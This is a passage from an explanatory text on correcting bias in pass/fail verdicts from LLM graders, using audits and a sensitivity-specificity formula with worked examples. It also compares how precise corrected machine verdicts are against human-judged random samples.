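A random audit of the 929 unflagged answers can correct this. They contain 24 more wrong passes than wrong fails, so an audit would show on average that their pass rate is about 2.6 points too high. Subtracting the excess would bring the overall figure back to 70%. With 300 audited answers, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.4 points, as large as the bias. The team could report that margin with the corrected figure, but without an audit the bias would stay hidden.

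Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, offer another correction for pass/fail verdicts. It uses the grader's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of bad answers it fails. If $p$ is the pass rate the grader reports, the corrected rate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a model that answers 30% of questions correctly would appear to score 48%, and one that answers 90% correctly would appear to score 84%. The grader overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above it, so weak and strong models look more alike than they are. Applying the formula to the apparent scores recovers the true rates of 30% and 90%.

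The team has to estimate both error rates from answers that humans have also judged, and it can't use only the flagged answers. In the pass/fail example, the grader is wrong on 37% of the roughly 71 flagged answers, compared with 10% of all answers. The error rates must also describe the same verdicts as the pass rate. Before human review, the grader's sensitivity is 0.929 and its specificity is 0.833. Correcting the reported 70% pass rate with these figures gives 70%, which is the true rate. Applying them to the 72.4% pass rate after human review would give 73.1%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure.

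This formula works even when the human-judged sample contains a different share of good answers from the batch the team is grading. A team can therefore reuse the sample as models improve, as long as the grader's error rates on good and bad answers stay the same. Those rates may change with the type of text. For example, the law exam graders described earlier did worse on solutions by language models than on solutions by people.

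Lee and colleagues tested the correction on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, with GPT-4.1 mini as the grader. The correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were wide, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points.

They also asked whether it would be better to have humans judge a random sample of answers and not use a grader. If a grader is equally good at recognising good and bad answers, their formula implies that it must be right at least 85% of the time to give a more precise estimate than the human sample, even with an unlimited number of graded answers. None of the seven graders they tested on the chatbot votes was good enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was on an easier benchmark. A team that needs only a single average may therefore get a more precise figure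 from human verdicts on a few hundred randomly chosen answers than from thousands of corrected machine verdicts.
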